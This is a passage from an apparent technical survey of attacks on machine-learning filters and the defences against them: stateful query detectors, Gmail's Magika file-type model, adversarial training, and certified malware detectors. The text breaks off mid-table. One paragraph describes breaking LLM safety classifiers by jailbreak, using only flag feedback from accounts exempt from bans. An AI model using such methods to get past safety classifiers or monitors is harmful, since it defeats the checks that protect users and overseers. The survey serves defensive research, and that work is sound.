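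The cost formula applies to any filter, but the egg-dropping trick only works when inputs can change smoothly from harmless to harmful. Pictures allow this because any blend of two pictures is still a picture, but a program halfway between a calculator and ransomware would normally crash. Someone attacking a malware detector can still compare attacks by counting flags, but needs other ways to avoid them.

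Eykholt and colleagues accept that weighting queries unequally is a step towards realism, but argue that the cautious attacks are still far too noisy, since "even a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert defenders". They compare a filter with a login page, which locks an account after a few wrong passwords.

This objection is strong against the straight-line-distance attacks, which still needed around 600 flags or more per picture. It is weaker against the attack on the commercial detector, which drew 79 flags, but only if the attacker spreads the flags over a dozen accounts and the platform doesn't connect those accounts. On a single account, 79 flags would be more than ten times the number that stops a Facebook user from posting. A platform could also detect the attack by comparing uploads from different accounts, because they would include many versions of the same picture.

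Debenedetti and colleagues suggest measuring defences partly by how many flagged queries an attacker needs before succeeding. A filter can improve on this measure without becoming more accurate, for example if its owner reports verdicts less precisely, so that the attacker learns less from each flag. The measure is useful only if the owner acts on flags. If the owner ignores them, an attacker who needs 5,000 flagged queries can keep trying until one succeeds.

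Chatbot filters face the same problem. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues broke leading AI safety classifiers using only feedback on whether each query was flagged. They used accounts that were not subject to bans. Repeated flags on a standard account would probably have led to a ban, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute. Davies and colleagues concluded that defenders should look for suspicious patterns across many queries as well as judging each one.

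## Defences that remember earlier queries

Most attacks in the previous section submit many slightly different versions of one input. A filter that checks each query separately misses the pattern, because no single query looks odd. A stateful defence records past queries and compares each new one with them.

The repetition is easy to measure in attacks on image classifiers. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than pairs of photographs picked at random. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, divide these defences into parts, of which four matter most here:

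- The fingerprint is a short summary of a query, which saves the service from storing the whole picture.
- The store holds past fingerprints, either separately for each account or together for all users.
- The similarity rule sets how close two fingerprints must be to count as a match.
- The response is what the service does about a match, such as rejecting the query, slowing the user down or banning the account.

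### Counting matches within one account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the first defence of this kind against evasion. It fingerprints each picture as a list of 256 numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar numbers to a picture and to a rotated, shifted or brightened copy. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the service bans the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures arriving in random order.

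In tests on small colour photographs, two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but one triggered 288 detections in 14,720 queries and the other 6,377 in 325,200. Both rates work out to about one ban every 51 queries, the fastest the rule allows, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries to average over. An attacker therefore needs roughly one account per 51 queries, and the defence's strength depends on attacks needing thousands of queries.

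Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who disguise each test picture to make it look unrelated to the last. The best attacker succeeded 76% of the time and used up 97 accounts per success. The researchers also considered a hypothetical attacker who knows when the next ban is due and avoids it by adding unrelated pictures. If the service remembers each user's last 10,000 queries, this attacker needs about 970,000 queries. At the prices of a commercial image service, that would cost about $1,500, compared with $20 for the best attack on an unprotected model.

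### One store for all users

An attacker with enough accounts can continue after each ban. Blacklight therefore compares every query with those from all users and rejects matching queries without banning anyone.

To fingerprint a picture, the program first rounds the pixel values to coarse steps, which removes most tiny changes. It then slides a window 20 values long along the picture and hashes the contents at each position, mixed with a secret number so that attackers can't calculate the result themselves. It keeps 50 of the hashes, and two pictures match if they share more than 25. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and so 3,053 window positions. Changing one value alters the contents at no more than 20 positions, less than 1%, so a slightly altered copy keeps nearly all of its 50 hashes. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, and a search takes a few milliseconds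 however many are stored.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks. It detected all of them, usually within two to six queries, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries. This result means little on handwritten digits, because four of the five attacks usually failed there even without a defence. It is more impressive on small colour photographs, where the attacks normally needed about 760 to 6,400 queries.

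Attackers who kept going got past Chen and colleagues' detector on those photographs between 78% and 100% of the time. The detector flagged only one attack query in every 51, or just under 2%. But the comparison assumes that new accounts are free, while the older design relies on them costing something.

Blacklight regularly clears its store of earlier queries, for instance once a day, so an attacker could stop at each rejection and resume after the next reset. The researchers calculated that the fastest attack would take about three years this way.

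### Attacks that adapt to the similarity rule

Feng and colleagues modified six attacks to adjust to whatever similarity rule a service uses, then tested them against Blacklight and PIHA, a newer defence that also has a shared store but uses a perceptual hash. The table gives the range of success rates across the six attacks.

| Pictures | Blacklight, original attacks | Blacklight, adaptive attacks | PIHA, original attacks | PIHA, adaptive attacks |
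|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 0% | 81–99% | 0–29% | 67–99% |
| Larger photographs | 0% | 38–100% | 0–28% | 46–100% |
| Faces | 0% | 73–100% | 0–39% | 70–100% |

The defences share a weakness, because an attacker can tell whether a query was too similar to an earlier one by seeing whether it is rejected. Adapting is also cheap. On small photographs, one attack needed about 1,540 queries against Blacklight, up from about 900 against an unprotected model. At commercial prices, the extra queries cost from under $1 to about $18 per picture. Those prices include no penalty for rejected queries, because Blacklight does not ban users.

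The account-based detector did no better. Attacks developed since 2019 got past it at least 98% of the time using 2 to 21 accounts. They need far fewer queries than older attacks, as few as 67 in one case, and the detector allows about 50 queries per account.

When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight's rule stricter, its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining Blacklight and PIHA left attack success rates between 63% and 95%.

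### Frames from one camera

A service can't make the rule much stricter, because ordinary users also send similar inputs. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a limit on how many probes such a defence can catch.

Suppose that two queries match if their fingerprints differ by at most τ. Let M be the average distance between two ordinary inputs, and suppose that the fingerprint stretches any distance by a factor between K_L and K_U. If the service wants at most a share f of ordinary pairs to match, then τ can't exceed K_U × M / (1 − f). A probe that differs from an earlier query by a random change δ can match it only if the size of δ is at most τ / K_L. Together these give

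share of probes caught ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − f) ).

Reducing false matches lowers the limit on the right, so the defence can catch fewer probes. Probes that are more spread out also exceed the limit more often. But the formula gives little idea of how large the effect is, since cutting f from 1% to 0.1% lowers the limit by less than 1%. It also covers only one pair of inputs, whereas a defence with a shared store compares each query with everything in it, so chance matches add up as they do with perceptual hashes. Measurements by Hooda and colleagues are more useful. On up to a million pictures, catching more probes always meant more false positives, for both Blacklight and PIHA.

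Defences that remember earlier queries can mistake harmless ones for an attack when they are nearly identical, such as consecutive stills that a security camera sends to a classifier. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the frames of 100 face videos as queries. None were part of an attack, but Blacklight flagged 31.68% of them and PIHA flagged 23.66%.

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026), Lee, Fang and Chang tested whether retuning Blacklight would help. They made 100 runs of each kind, with 50 queries per run, and counted how many runs each detector flagged. The table shows the results with a classifier for small photographs.

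| Detector | Attacks flagged | Copies of one picture with random noise flagged | Camera stills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Blacklight, retuned | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Retuning removed the false alarms but let nearly half of the attacks through.

### Looking at the whole history

The two newest detectors do not rely on a single match. Li, Zhang and colleagues link each new query to the most similar earlier one, so that related queries form a network. An attack produces a dense network with a regular shape, because the attacker repeatedly tests many points around one picture and then moves to a slightly different one. Ordinary queries form small, scattered groups. Once a network has more than 15 queries, the detector uses a statistical check and a neural network to test whether it looks like an attack.

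Feng and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against this detector 4.08% of the time on average, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The detector also flagged only 0.23% of the video frames. It did worst against two of the attacks on small photographs, which succeeded 20% and 18% of the time. Those attacks sometimes finish within ten queries, before the detector has seen enough queries to detect them.

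The adaptive attacks in this test were designed to avoid single matches. The researchers argue that a larger step between queries would make attacks fail more often, but they didn't build an attack that tries to make its whole network look ordinary. Blacklight also caught most of the adaptive attacks its developers tried, but Feng and colleagues later designed ones that beat it.

Lee and colleagues' detector adds the classifier's own scores. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the score for the original label drifts over time. Frames from a fixed camera should give scores that vary without a trend. The detector first collects similar queries using a loose rule and then applies a standard test, the Ljung–Box test, to their scores:

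Q = n(n + 2) × Σ ρₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries, ρₖ is the correlation between scores that are k queries apart, and the sum runs over several values of k. A large Q means earlier scores help to predict later ones. Random variation produces a Q above the chosen cut-off only 2.5% of the time. In trials, runs of 15 queries were enough to detect every attack. Scores can also drift for harmless reasons, such as a car driving towards the camera, so the false positive rate may be higher on busier footage.

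In a larger test that mixed attacks with ordinary pictures and camera stills, the detector found between 98% and 100% of the attack queries, depending on the attack. Its false positive rate on larger photographs averaged 0.06, compared with 0.42 for Blacklight. The paper defines that rate both as the share of harmless queries flagged and as the share of flags that are wrong. With 50 attack queries among 7,000 harmless ones, a rate of 0.06 would mean 420 wrong flags under the first definition and about three under the second.

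Lee and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on 20 pictures from each of two collections, and neither ever got past the similarity stage. But the same two attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on small photographs, although Feng and colleagues had succeeded with them 82% and 98% of the time. Lee and colleagues' versions were apparently weaker, so the failures are only thin evidence that the defence withstands adaptive attackers.

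### Malware and text

Checking whether queries resemble earlier ones suits images better than programs. An attacker who wants to disguise malware usually adds or replaces whole features, such as functions copied from harmless software, so successive versions can look quite different. In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested three earlier stateful defences on Android and Windows malware, and black-box attacks evaded them at least 60% of the time in most cases.

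MalProtect measures several properties of recent queries from all users, including how similar they are, how many features they share and how unusual they are, which it measures with a network trained to reconstruct ordinary inputs. A small model combines these measurements into a verdict. The same attacks succeeded at most about 18% of the time, and about 20% when the attacker also had the training data. Similarity influenced the verdicts less than how unusual the queries were.

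Rashid and Such attacked feature vectors rather than working programs, and their store held only 10,000 queries. A service that receives 10 million files a day would fill it in about a minute and a half, and a slow attacker could wait that long between tests. A larger store would probably contain more harmless near-repeats, since software companies scan many successive versions of the same program.

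Feng and colleagues also attacked a stateful malware detector for industrial devices, and five of their six attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time. The detector treats a program as a grid of bytes, like a picture, and many of the altered programs probably wouldn't run.

These defences have had little testing on text. In a small experiment on 100 film reviews, Blacklight cut the success rate of a synonym-swapping attack from 100% to 0%. An adaptive version of the attack then succeeded 78% of the time by changing about a fifth of the words, which may be too many for a message that still has to persuade its reader. Chatbots pose a further difficulty because people often reword a harmless question after it is blocked, and a rule that flags similar queries would treat this as probing.

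### Bans, identity checks and vague replies

Companies ban accounts on a large scale (Anthropic issued 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025), but they don't publish how many of the bans were for probing a filter. They probably can't ban people for one query that resembles an earlier one, because even at Chen and colleagues' false positive rate of 0.1%, an honest user who uploads a lot of photographs would probably lose the account eventually. Rejecting the query, as Blacklight does, penalises an honest user much less. Facebook's gradual restrictions are a compromise between rejecting queries and banning accounts.

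The value of a ban depends on the price of a replacement account. The newer attack that needs the most accounts uses 21, which would cost less than $2 at the average worldwide price of a Meta verification code but about $104 at the Japanese price. Identity checks can therefore matter more than a better similarity rule. Chen and colleagues had in mind requiring a valid credit card, a phone number or a fee for each account. A stricter check, such as an identity document, would also help a service recognise a banned person who comes back. However, it would deter some honest users and wouldn't stop an attacker who buys access through somebody else's account, as customers of the networks that resell Claude do.

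A service can also give attackers less information by delaying its bans. If it bans an account at once, the attacker knows which query caused the ban. Chen and colleagues calculated that a careful attacker could learn about 5.6 bits about the secret fingerprint from each banned account. If the service instead waits until the account's number of queries reaches the next power of two, such as 64, 128 or 256, the attacker learns at most 4.4 bits. However, an account might then last for twice as many queries, so an ordinary attack might need only half as many accounts. Delaying bans is therefore worthwhile only if attackers are trying to work out the fingerprint itself.

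Misleading answers have worse drawbacks. Feng and colleagues considered answering suspicious queries with random labels. They point out that an attacker could detect this from the pattern of answers, and that a random label will sometimes be the wrong label the attacker wanted, so a filter could let a banned picture through by chance. Li, Shan and colleagues rejected the idea partly because inventing convincing false answers takes extra computing.

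A filter is safer if it gives the same refusal for a banned picture and for a query that is too similar to earlier ones, because the attacker then can't tell which rule a failed test broke. Spammers on Facebook already face something like this, because several layers of checks can block a post and the response varies. But honest users don't learn what to change either. Secrecy can also draw strong objections, as it did when Anthropic planned to weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers without telling anyone.

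Stateful defences don't help when an attacker prepares the whole attack on a substitute model and sends the service a single query. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples.

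## Making detectors harder to fool

A detector that sees an attacker's file only once has one chance to judge it correctly. Google's attempts to solve this problem in Gmail are the best-documented case from a working product.

### Gmail's file-type model

Gmail's most thorough malware scanners are too slow to run on every attachment. After a quick signature check, a small neural network called Magika identifies the attachment's type, and Gmail sends the file to a specialised scanner for that type. Google reported that Magika let it send 11% more files to its specialised document scanners. But when Magika gets the type wrong, the file goes to the wrong scanner, which may miss the malware.

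Google had released Magika, its file-type classifier, as open-source software, and Gmail was using the public parameters, so anyone could get white-box access to one part of Gmail's malware filter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, published in October 2025, researchers mostly from Google measured how easily an attacker with that access could fool Magika. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. In tests on 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five of those bytes made Magika misidentify the type 90% of the time, if the researchers allowed changes that broke the file. They needed 13 bytes to reach 90% across seven common formats when they changed only bytes that the file format leaves free.

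With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers also got one malicious PDF through the whole pipeline to a second account of their own. Gmail has other checks, including rules based on file extensions, so the 90% figure overstates an attacker's chance of delivering malware to a Gmail user.

The simplest remedy was to train the same design again from a new random seed and keep the new parameters private. Attacks prepared on a single substitute model then succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, down from 90% for an attacker with direct access. But attackers can train more substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them at once. One extra substitute noticeably raised the success rate, and many brought the attack close to its original strength. Hiding which parts of the file the model reads failed in the same way. With up to 4,096 substitutes, the researchers pushed the success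 rate back above 90%.

Google's deployed defence adds a secret key. AES, a standard encryption method, scrambles data in 16-byte blocks over at least ten rounds. The private version of Magika puts its 1,536 input bytes through one such round before the neural network reads them, and Google trained the network on bytes scrambled this way. The same 16 bytes always give the same result, so the usual opening of a PDF still produces a pattern the network can learn. An attacker without the key can't train a substitute on the same patterns. One round also spreads a change in one byte over several others, which makes its effect hard to predict.

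The researchers gave their attacker 512 substitutes, each with a different key. Even then, changing 50 bytes fooled the detector only 20% of the time, and some of those successes may be ordinary mistakes on heavily altered files. The extra step takes less than a microsecond per file. More rounds would hide more, but they also destroy the patterns the detector relies on, so accuracy drops sharply.

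The defence doesn't stop an attacker who obtains the key or who can send the live system a very large number of queries. The researchers only wanted Magika to stop being the easiest part of the pipeline to beat. Magika's developers had never presented it as robust, and had openly invited people to attack it. It became a security component when Gmail started using it to choose the scanner, because fooling Magika could then be as useful to an attacker as fooling the scanner. OBELISK's quickest version had the same weakness, since a low score from its static model let a file skip the behavioural check.

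### Training on altered malware

The Google researchers also tried adversarial training, which means training the model on altered examples with their correct labels. When the training covered changes of up to 10 bytes, accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97%. At 15 bytes it fell below 90%. An attacker who changed more bytes than the training covered succeeded nearly every time, and the researchers dropped the idea.

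In general, adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that

minimise the average over (x, y) of max { loss(f_θ(x′), y) : x′ in Δ(x) }.

Here y is the correct label, the loss measures how wrong the model's output is, and Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker could produce. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause, and the developer adjusts θ to make it as small as possible. In image research, Δ(x) is every picture within ε of the original. For malware, it should contain the programs that meet the constraints on a working attack, however different they look from the original. Training on the wrong set can be nearly useless, as Berger and colleagues found when they used feature vectors that no program produces.

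In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) tested a model from a widely used commercial antivirus product by building an attacker to fool it. The model reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, including the files it touched, the commands it ran and the Windows functions it looked up. The attacker used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, and earned one point whenever an altered report got past the model. It could add entries to a report or replace most existing ones, such as a file name. It couldn't remove entries or replace Windows functions, because that might break the malware.

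The researchers ran 15 rounds of attacks, retraining the model after each one on both altered and unaltered reports. For the final test, they trained a new attacker from scratch and used reports they had held back. The table compares the result with that of training on changes calculated from the model's gradients, the usual method for images.

| Training method | Attacks that succeeded, up to 1,000 changes | Attacks that succeeded, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
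|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based adversarial training | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Reinforcement-learning attacker | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

An average report has about 1,000 entries, so these limits are generous. Before the retraining, ten changes were often enough to fool the model. The gradient method barely helped, probably because it mostly produced reports that no working program would generate. Before retraining against the learned attacker, the model gave a lot of weight to files, whose names a malware author can easily change. Afterwards it relied more on registry keys (entries in Windows' settings database), Windows functions and commands.

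Training took about 45 hours because the researchers edited the sandbox reports directly. Running every altered program in a sandbox for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years. The shortcut assumes that a working program could produce each edited report, and the researchers checked this by hand on only a few programs.

The success rate of nearly zero was measured on malware from three families, chosen because they act maliciously even without an internet connection, so the model had an easier task than a real antivirus product does. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove that a model resists a share p of attacks exactly when the best possible attacker succeeds with the remaining share, 1 − p. A trained attacker may not be the best possible one, so its failures don't show that every attacker would fail. The attacker also wasn't allowed to rewrite the source code, which malware developers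 can do.

*REPLICANT* (August 2026) gives better evidence on how much the choice of training attacker matters. It introduces a reinforcement-learning attacker for Android apps and trains detectors against it. Both that attacker and the 2020 code-copying attack succeeded less than 17% of the time against these detectors. Detectors trained only against the 2020 attack were more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. But in these tests, the attacker copied harmless code from the same collection used in training. The protection shrank as the attacker's collection grew beyond the one used in training.

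In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), adding correctly labelled altered files to the training data reduced evasion on both collections tested. None of the project's attack tools did well against models trained on EMBER2024. Those models may be harder to fool, but low success rates can also reflect poor attack tools. The project had constant trouble getting attack software to run reliably, and better tools could succeed more often.

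Most features that Android malware detectors use are yes-or-no, so a gradient attack has to round the fractional changes it calculates, which can undo much of the attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, designed a better way to round. Against an undefended network, their method raised one standard attack's success rate to 100%, from 49% with the best older rounding method.

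They then built a new attack around the method and tested it on eight detectors. Four of these add a second model that looks for signs of tampering, and the attack beat each of them more than 90% of the time by changing fewer than ten features. Two adversarially trained detectors held up better against small changes, but the attack succeeded 99.45% and 96.62% of the time when the number of changes was unlimited. Against PAD-SMA, the strongest defence, none of 15 earlier attacks had succeeded more than 16.55% of the time, even with unlimited changes. The new attack succeeded 36% of the time with fewer than ten changes, 90% with 50, and 95% with no limit. PAD-SMA also needs far more computation than the runner-up and wrongly flags more harmless apps.

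These attacks had full access to the models and changed feature vectors, not apps. Some of the vectors may not correspond to any working app, so success rates with real apps are probably lower. The earlier figures still greatly overstated the detectors' robustness, because they came from attacks that rounding had severely weakened.

### Features that can only go up

Somebody who has only a finished program can easily add things to it, but can rarely remove anything without breaking it. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, researchers at Inria in France and CISPA in Germany build a defence on this asymmetry. It has two conditions. Nothing the attacker can do may lower any feature, and the score may never fall when a feature rises. If the attacker can turn program P into P′, then

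φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and therefore f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)).

In a monotonic classifier, adding content to a program never lowers its score, so a flagged program stays flagged however much the attacker adds. This guarantee needs no limit ε on the size of the addition. In the spam filter described earlier, the word "meeting" had a weight of −0.9, so adding it lowered a message's spam score. A monotonic filter allows no negative weights, so adding harmless-looking words can't help the spammer.

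Most ordinary features fail the first condition. If a file of 1,000 bytes contains 100 zeros, the share of zeros is 10%, and adding 1,000 other bytes cuts it to 5%. The number of zeros would be safe, since adding bytes cannot lower it, but EMBER features include many shares and averages. The researchers therefore chose 40 features by hand, such as the number of sections, the number of imported functions and signs of tampering.

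The table shows how some of their detectors did against eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files. A random forest combines the outputs of separately trained decision trees by averaging or voting.

| Detector | Features | AUROC | Files that withstood every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 0.762 | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 0.946 | 98.5% |
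| Random forest with adversarial training | EMBER | 0.976 | about 95% |
| Random forest | EMBER features that no known attack lowered | 0.952 | 100% |

Of these detectors, only the monotonic one has a proof of robustness, but it is by far the worst at telling malware from harmless files. The two random forests with restricted features seem to offer a better trade-off, but their robustness has been shown only in tests that gave each attack just 60 seconds per file. Dropping features could also hurt detection more than AUROC suggests, because AUROC hardly reflects performance at the low false positive rates that antivirus products need.

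The Inria and CISPA researchers also prove that any detector that resists a set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic detector on suitably transformed features. This sounds more useful than it is, because one valid transformation is simply the robust detector's own score. To find a transformation in practice, they built ERDALT, a neural network that learns one from examples of attacks. Suppose attackers can swap calls to the Windows function CreateFile for the similar CreateFileEx. The count of one falls and the count of the other rises, so neither is safe, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT's first layer, L, learns combinations like this sum, under the condition that

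L(δ) ≥ 0 for every known change δ in the features.

Because L only multiplies and adds, the effect of many changes is the sum of their separate effects. None of those effects is negative, so the sum can't be either, and because the later layers are monotonic, the score can't fall. The proof requires a complete list of the attacker's possible changes, and each change must alter the features by the same amount in every program. Features that measure shares of a file's bytes don't meet the second requirement, since adding 1,000 bytes alters a small file's shares much more than a large one's.

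ERDALT withstood attacks on 96% of the files, with an AUROC of 0.930. Adversarially training a random forest on the same 1,033 attack examples gave about the same robustness and a higher AUROC. Combining ERDALT with adversarial training stopped every attack, but AUROC fell to 0.855. ERDALT's main advantage is that it is easier to see why it works and which features it ignores.

The same principle also failed in a subtler way when an earlier group forbade negative weights in MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) report in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* that the restricted network lost some accuracy because it could no longer use evidence that a file was harmless. They add that later researchers proved the restriction achieves nothing if the network compares two outputs, one for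 "malicious" and one for "harmless". Added content can't lower the malicious output, but it can raise the harmless output by more than it raises the malicious one. Gibert and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published results and left the design out of their comparison.

All of these designs assume that the attacker doesn't have the source code. That is reasonable for criminals who rent malware, but the developer who wrote it can delete an imported function and rebuild the program, which lowers a feature value that wasn't supposed to fall.

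### Votes on damaged copies

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the verdict on a particular file. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) obtains one by deleting most of the file. Its detector makes many copies, deletes each byte of each copy with probability p, uses a version of MalConv to label what is left of each, and returns the majority label.

Suppose a share μ of all possible copies gets the label "malicious", and an attacker then changes r bytes. In a random copy, all r changed bytes disappear with probability pʳ, and the remaining bytes are exactly those that the original file would have left. The change can therefore affect at most a share 1 − pʳ of the copies, so the new share μ′ satisfies

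μ′ ≥ μ − (1 − pʳ).

The verdict is safe as long as the right-hand side is at least one half, which means

r ≤ log(3/2 − μ) / log p.

If the detector deletes 99.5% of the bytes in each copy and 95% of the copies still look malicious, the guarantee covers changes of up to 119 bytes. If every copy looks malicious, it covers up to 138. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mix of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes, whose total is called the edit distance. The exact share of copies that look malicious is unknown, so they estimate it cautiously from 4,000 random copies, and each guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

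With 99.5% of bytes deleted, the certified accuracy at an edit distance of 128 bytes, meaning the share of test files for which the verdict was correct and no edit of up to 128 bytes could change it, was 91%. For comparison, when the researchers ran a vendor's YARA rules on a sample of programs, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could in principle undo most of them with an edit of that size.

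Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 98.9% to 96.5% on that collection. On another, from VirusTotal, it fell from 98.9% to 86.9% when the detector deleted 99% of the bytes. The typical guarantee there was only 68 bytes, so the 91% doesn't carry over to other files. The method is also slow. Making 1,000 copies of a one-megabyte file took about ten seconds in an unoptimised version. Certifying the roughly 28,000 VirusTotal test files took 500 hours, whereas plain MalConv classified them in four minutes.

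A malware filter can improve this tradeoff because its owner cares more about malware passing as harmless than about harmless files being flagged. Huang and colleagues lowered the share of votes needed for a "malicious" verdict from 50% to 5% and made the underlying model stricter to compensate. The typical guarantee rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malware and fell from 137 to 10 bytes for harmless files, which matters little if few attackers want harmless files flagged. The detector still missed about 7% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

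Even 578 bytes is far less than attackers often change. Huang and colleagues tested several published attacks without limiting the size of the edits. Two of them changed a median of 17 and 58 bytes, which the guarantees can cover, but they hardly ever fooled even the undefended model. The others changed between 17,000 and 2.1 million bytes. The attack with the largest edits added content from harmless programs. Random deletion cut that attack's success rate from 99% to 54% on the first collection but raised it from 76% to 100% on the VirusTotal files.

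The guarantee can't simply grow to match. By the formula, a detector covering 2.1 million edited bytes could keep only about one byte in three million, so most copies of a one-megabyte file would be empty. Since an altered program needn't resemble the original, its author can always add another two megabytes. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the input, which balances accuracy and robustness better across files of different sizes, but its guarantee is still stated as a number of edits.

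### Votes on separate chunks

Attackers who add content usually put it in a few large blocks, and Gibert and colleagues designed a certificate for that situation. Their detector cuts a file into chunks of, say, 512 bytes, labels each chunk separately and takes the majority. Added bytes can influence only the chunks that contain them. If n_m chunks look malicious and n_b look harmless, a block of s bytes can touch at most Δ = ⌈s/512⌉ + 1 chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The "malicious" verdict is safe if

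n_m ≥ n_b + Δ for inserted content, and n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ for overwritten content.

Overwriting counts double because it can move a vote from one side to the other. A byte inserted near the start would shift everything after it and change every chunk, so the detector first pads each section of the program to a whole number of chunks. The untouched sections then always divide in the same places.

A one-megabyte file has 2,048 chunks. If 1,900 look malicious and 148 look harmless, the verdict stays malicious even if an attacker inserts a block of up to about 896,000 bytes or overwrites one of up to 448,000. Random deletion could guarantee the verdict against changes of only a few hundred bytes. The calculation is exact because the detector labels every chunk and doesn't need to sample.

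The next table gives the certified accuracy of a MalConv version with 512-byte chunks.

| Size of the block, as a share of the file | Overwritten content | Inserted content |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The chunk detector's accuracy on unaltered files was 96.1%, compared with 97.0% for plain MalConv. For another network, the loss was larger, about 2.5 points. In a test with 10,000 bytes of hostile content, the chunk detector's accuracy on malware fell from 96.8% to 95.8%, while plain MalConv's fell from 94.2% to 85.0%.

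In the same test, the accuracy of random deletion fell from 97.8% to 73.8%. But Gibert and colleagues report deleting each byte with a probability of 3%, whereas Huang and colleagues used 97% in their own attack tests. If the 3% figure is right, the comparison used a much weaker version of the defence than its designers intended.

The chunk certificate no longer holds if an attacker can double the size of the file. Gibert and colleagues used only files of up to one megabyte, and the largest attack in the random-deletion study typically added two megabytes. Many small changes spread through the file would also defeat the certificate. In the example above, about 440 changes of two bytes each would use up its whole margin. Majority voting can also miss undisguised malware hidden inside a large legitimate program, because the malware may control only a few of the chunks and would then probably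 be outvoted.

### Certificates on features

Both of these methods read raw bytes. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply voting to 2,381 EMBER features instead. They sort the features into groups of about 50, set some groups to zero at random, add random noise to some of the remaining features, and let boosted trees vote on 50 such versions. From the votes they calculate a cautious lower estimate p_low of the majority's true share, and from that a radius

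R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_low),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If 90 of 100 versions look malicious and σ is 0.3, p_low is about 0.78 and R about 0.23. Accuracy on unaltered files didn't suffer, at 99.81% compared with 99.75% for the plain trees. With heavy random noise in 40% of the feature groups, the plain trees caught 87% of malware and the voting version 99.6%.

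The certificate has two problems. First, the formula comes from image research, where noise is added to every input value. Giri and colleagues add it to only about a tenth of the features they keep, and the original proof doesn't cover that. Second, a radius of 0.23 in feature space means little for a program. Unless the developer has rescaled the features, adding one readable string to a file raises EMBER's string count by 1, more than four times the radius.

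The experiments on real files don't show whether the voting helps against attackers either. Giri and colleagues ran both detectors on malware rewritten by a tool that changes a program's code but keeps its behaviour. The plain trees still caught 99.80% of it, and the voting version caught 99.86%. A gap appeared only when the researchers added artificial noise to the rewritten files' feature vectors, which an attacker who has to produce a working program can't do directly.

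## Retraining, drift and poisoned labels

The defences described so far are designed for a detector that doesn't change, but owners keep updating the detectors they use. As new files or messages arrive, people or programs label them, and the owner trains a new version on the larger collection.

This limits how long each evasion works. An altered picture that fools a fixed image classifier will fool it for as long as anyone uses it. An altered program becomes less useful once the first victim opens it, because the antivirus vendor may get a copy, block its hash within minutes (as Microsoft did with Bad Rabbit) and train the next model on it. The method used to alter the program can keep working much longer. For example, seven months of updates barely affected the imitations of 11 antivirus products described earlier.

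Malware and harmless software both change over time, so a model trained on last year's files becomes less accurate on this year's. Researchers call this concept drift.

### Random tests flatter a detector

Researchers often test a classifier by splitting their examples at random into a training set and a test set. With malware, this lets the model train on samples newer than some of those it is tested on. A random split also usually puts members of the same family of closely related malware in both sets, whereas in real use the newest families are missing from the training data.

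*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. It tested DREBIN, the detector that adds up weights, and MaMaDroid, which looks at which functions in an app call which others. The time-ordered tests used apps from 2014 for training and apps from the next two years for testing. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
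|---|---|---|
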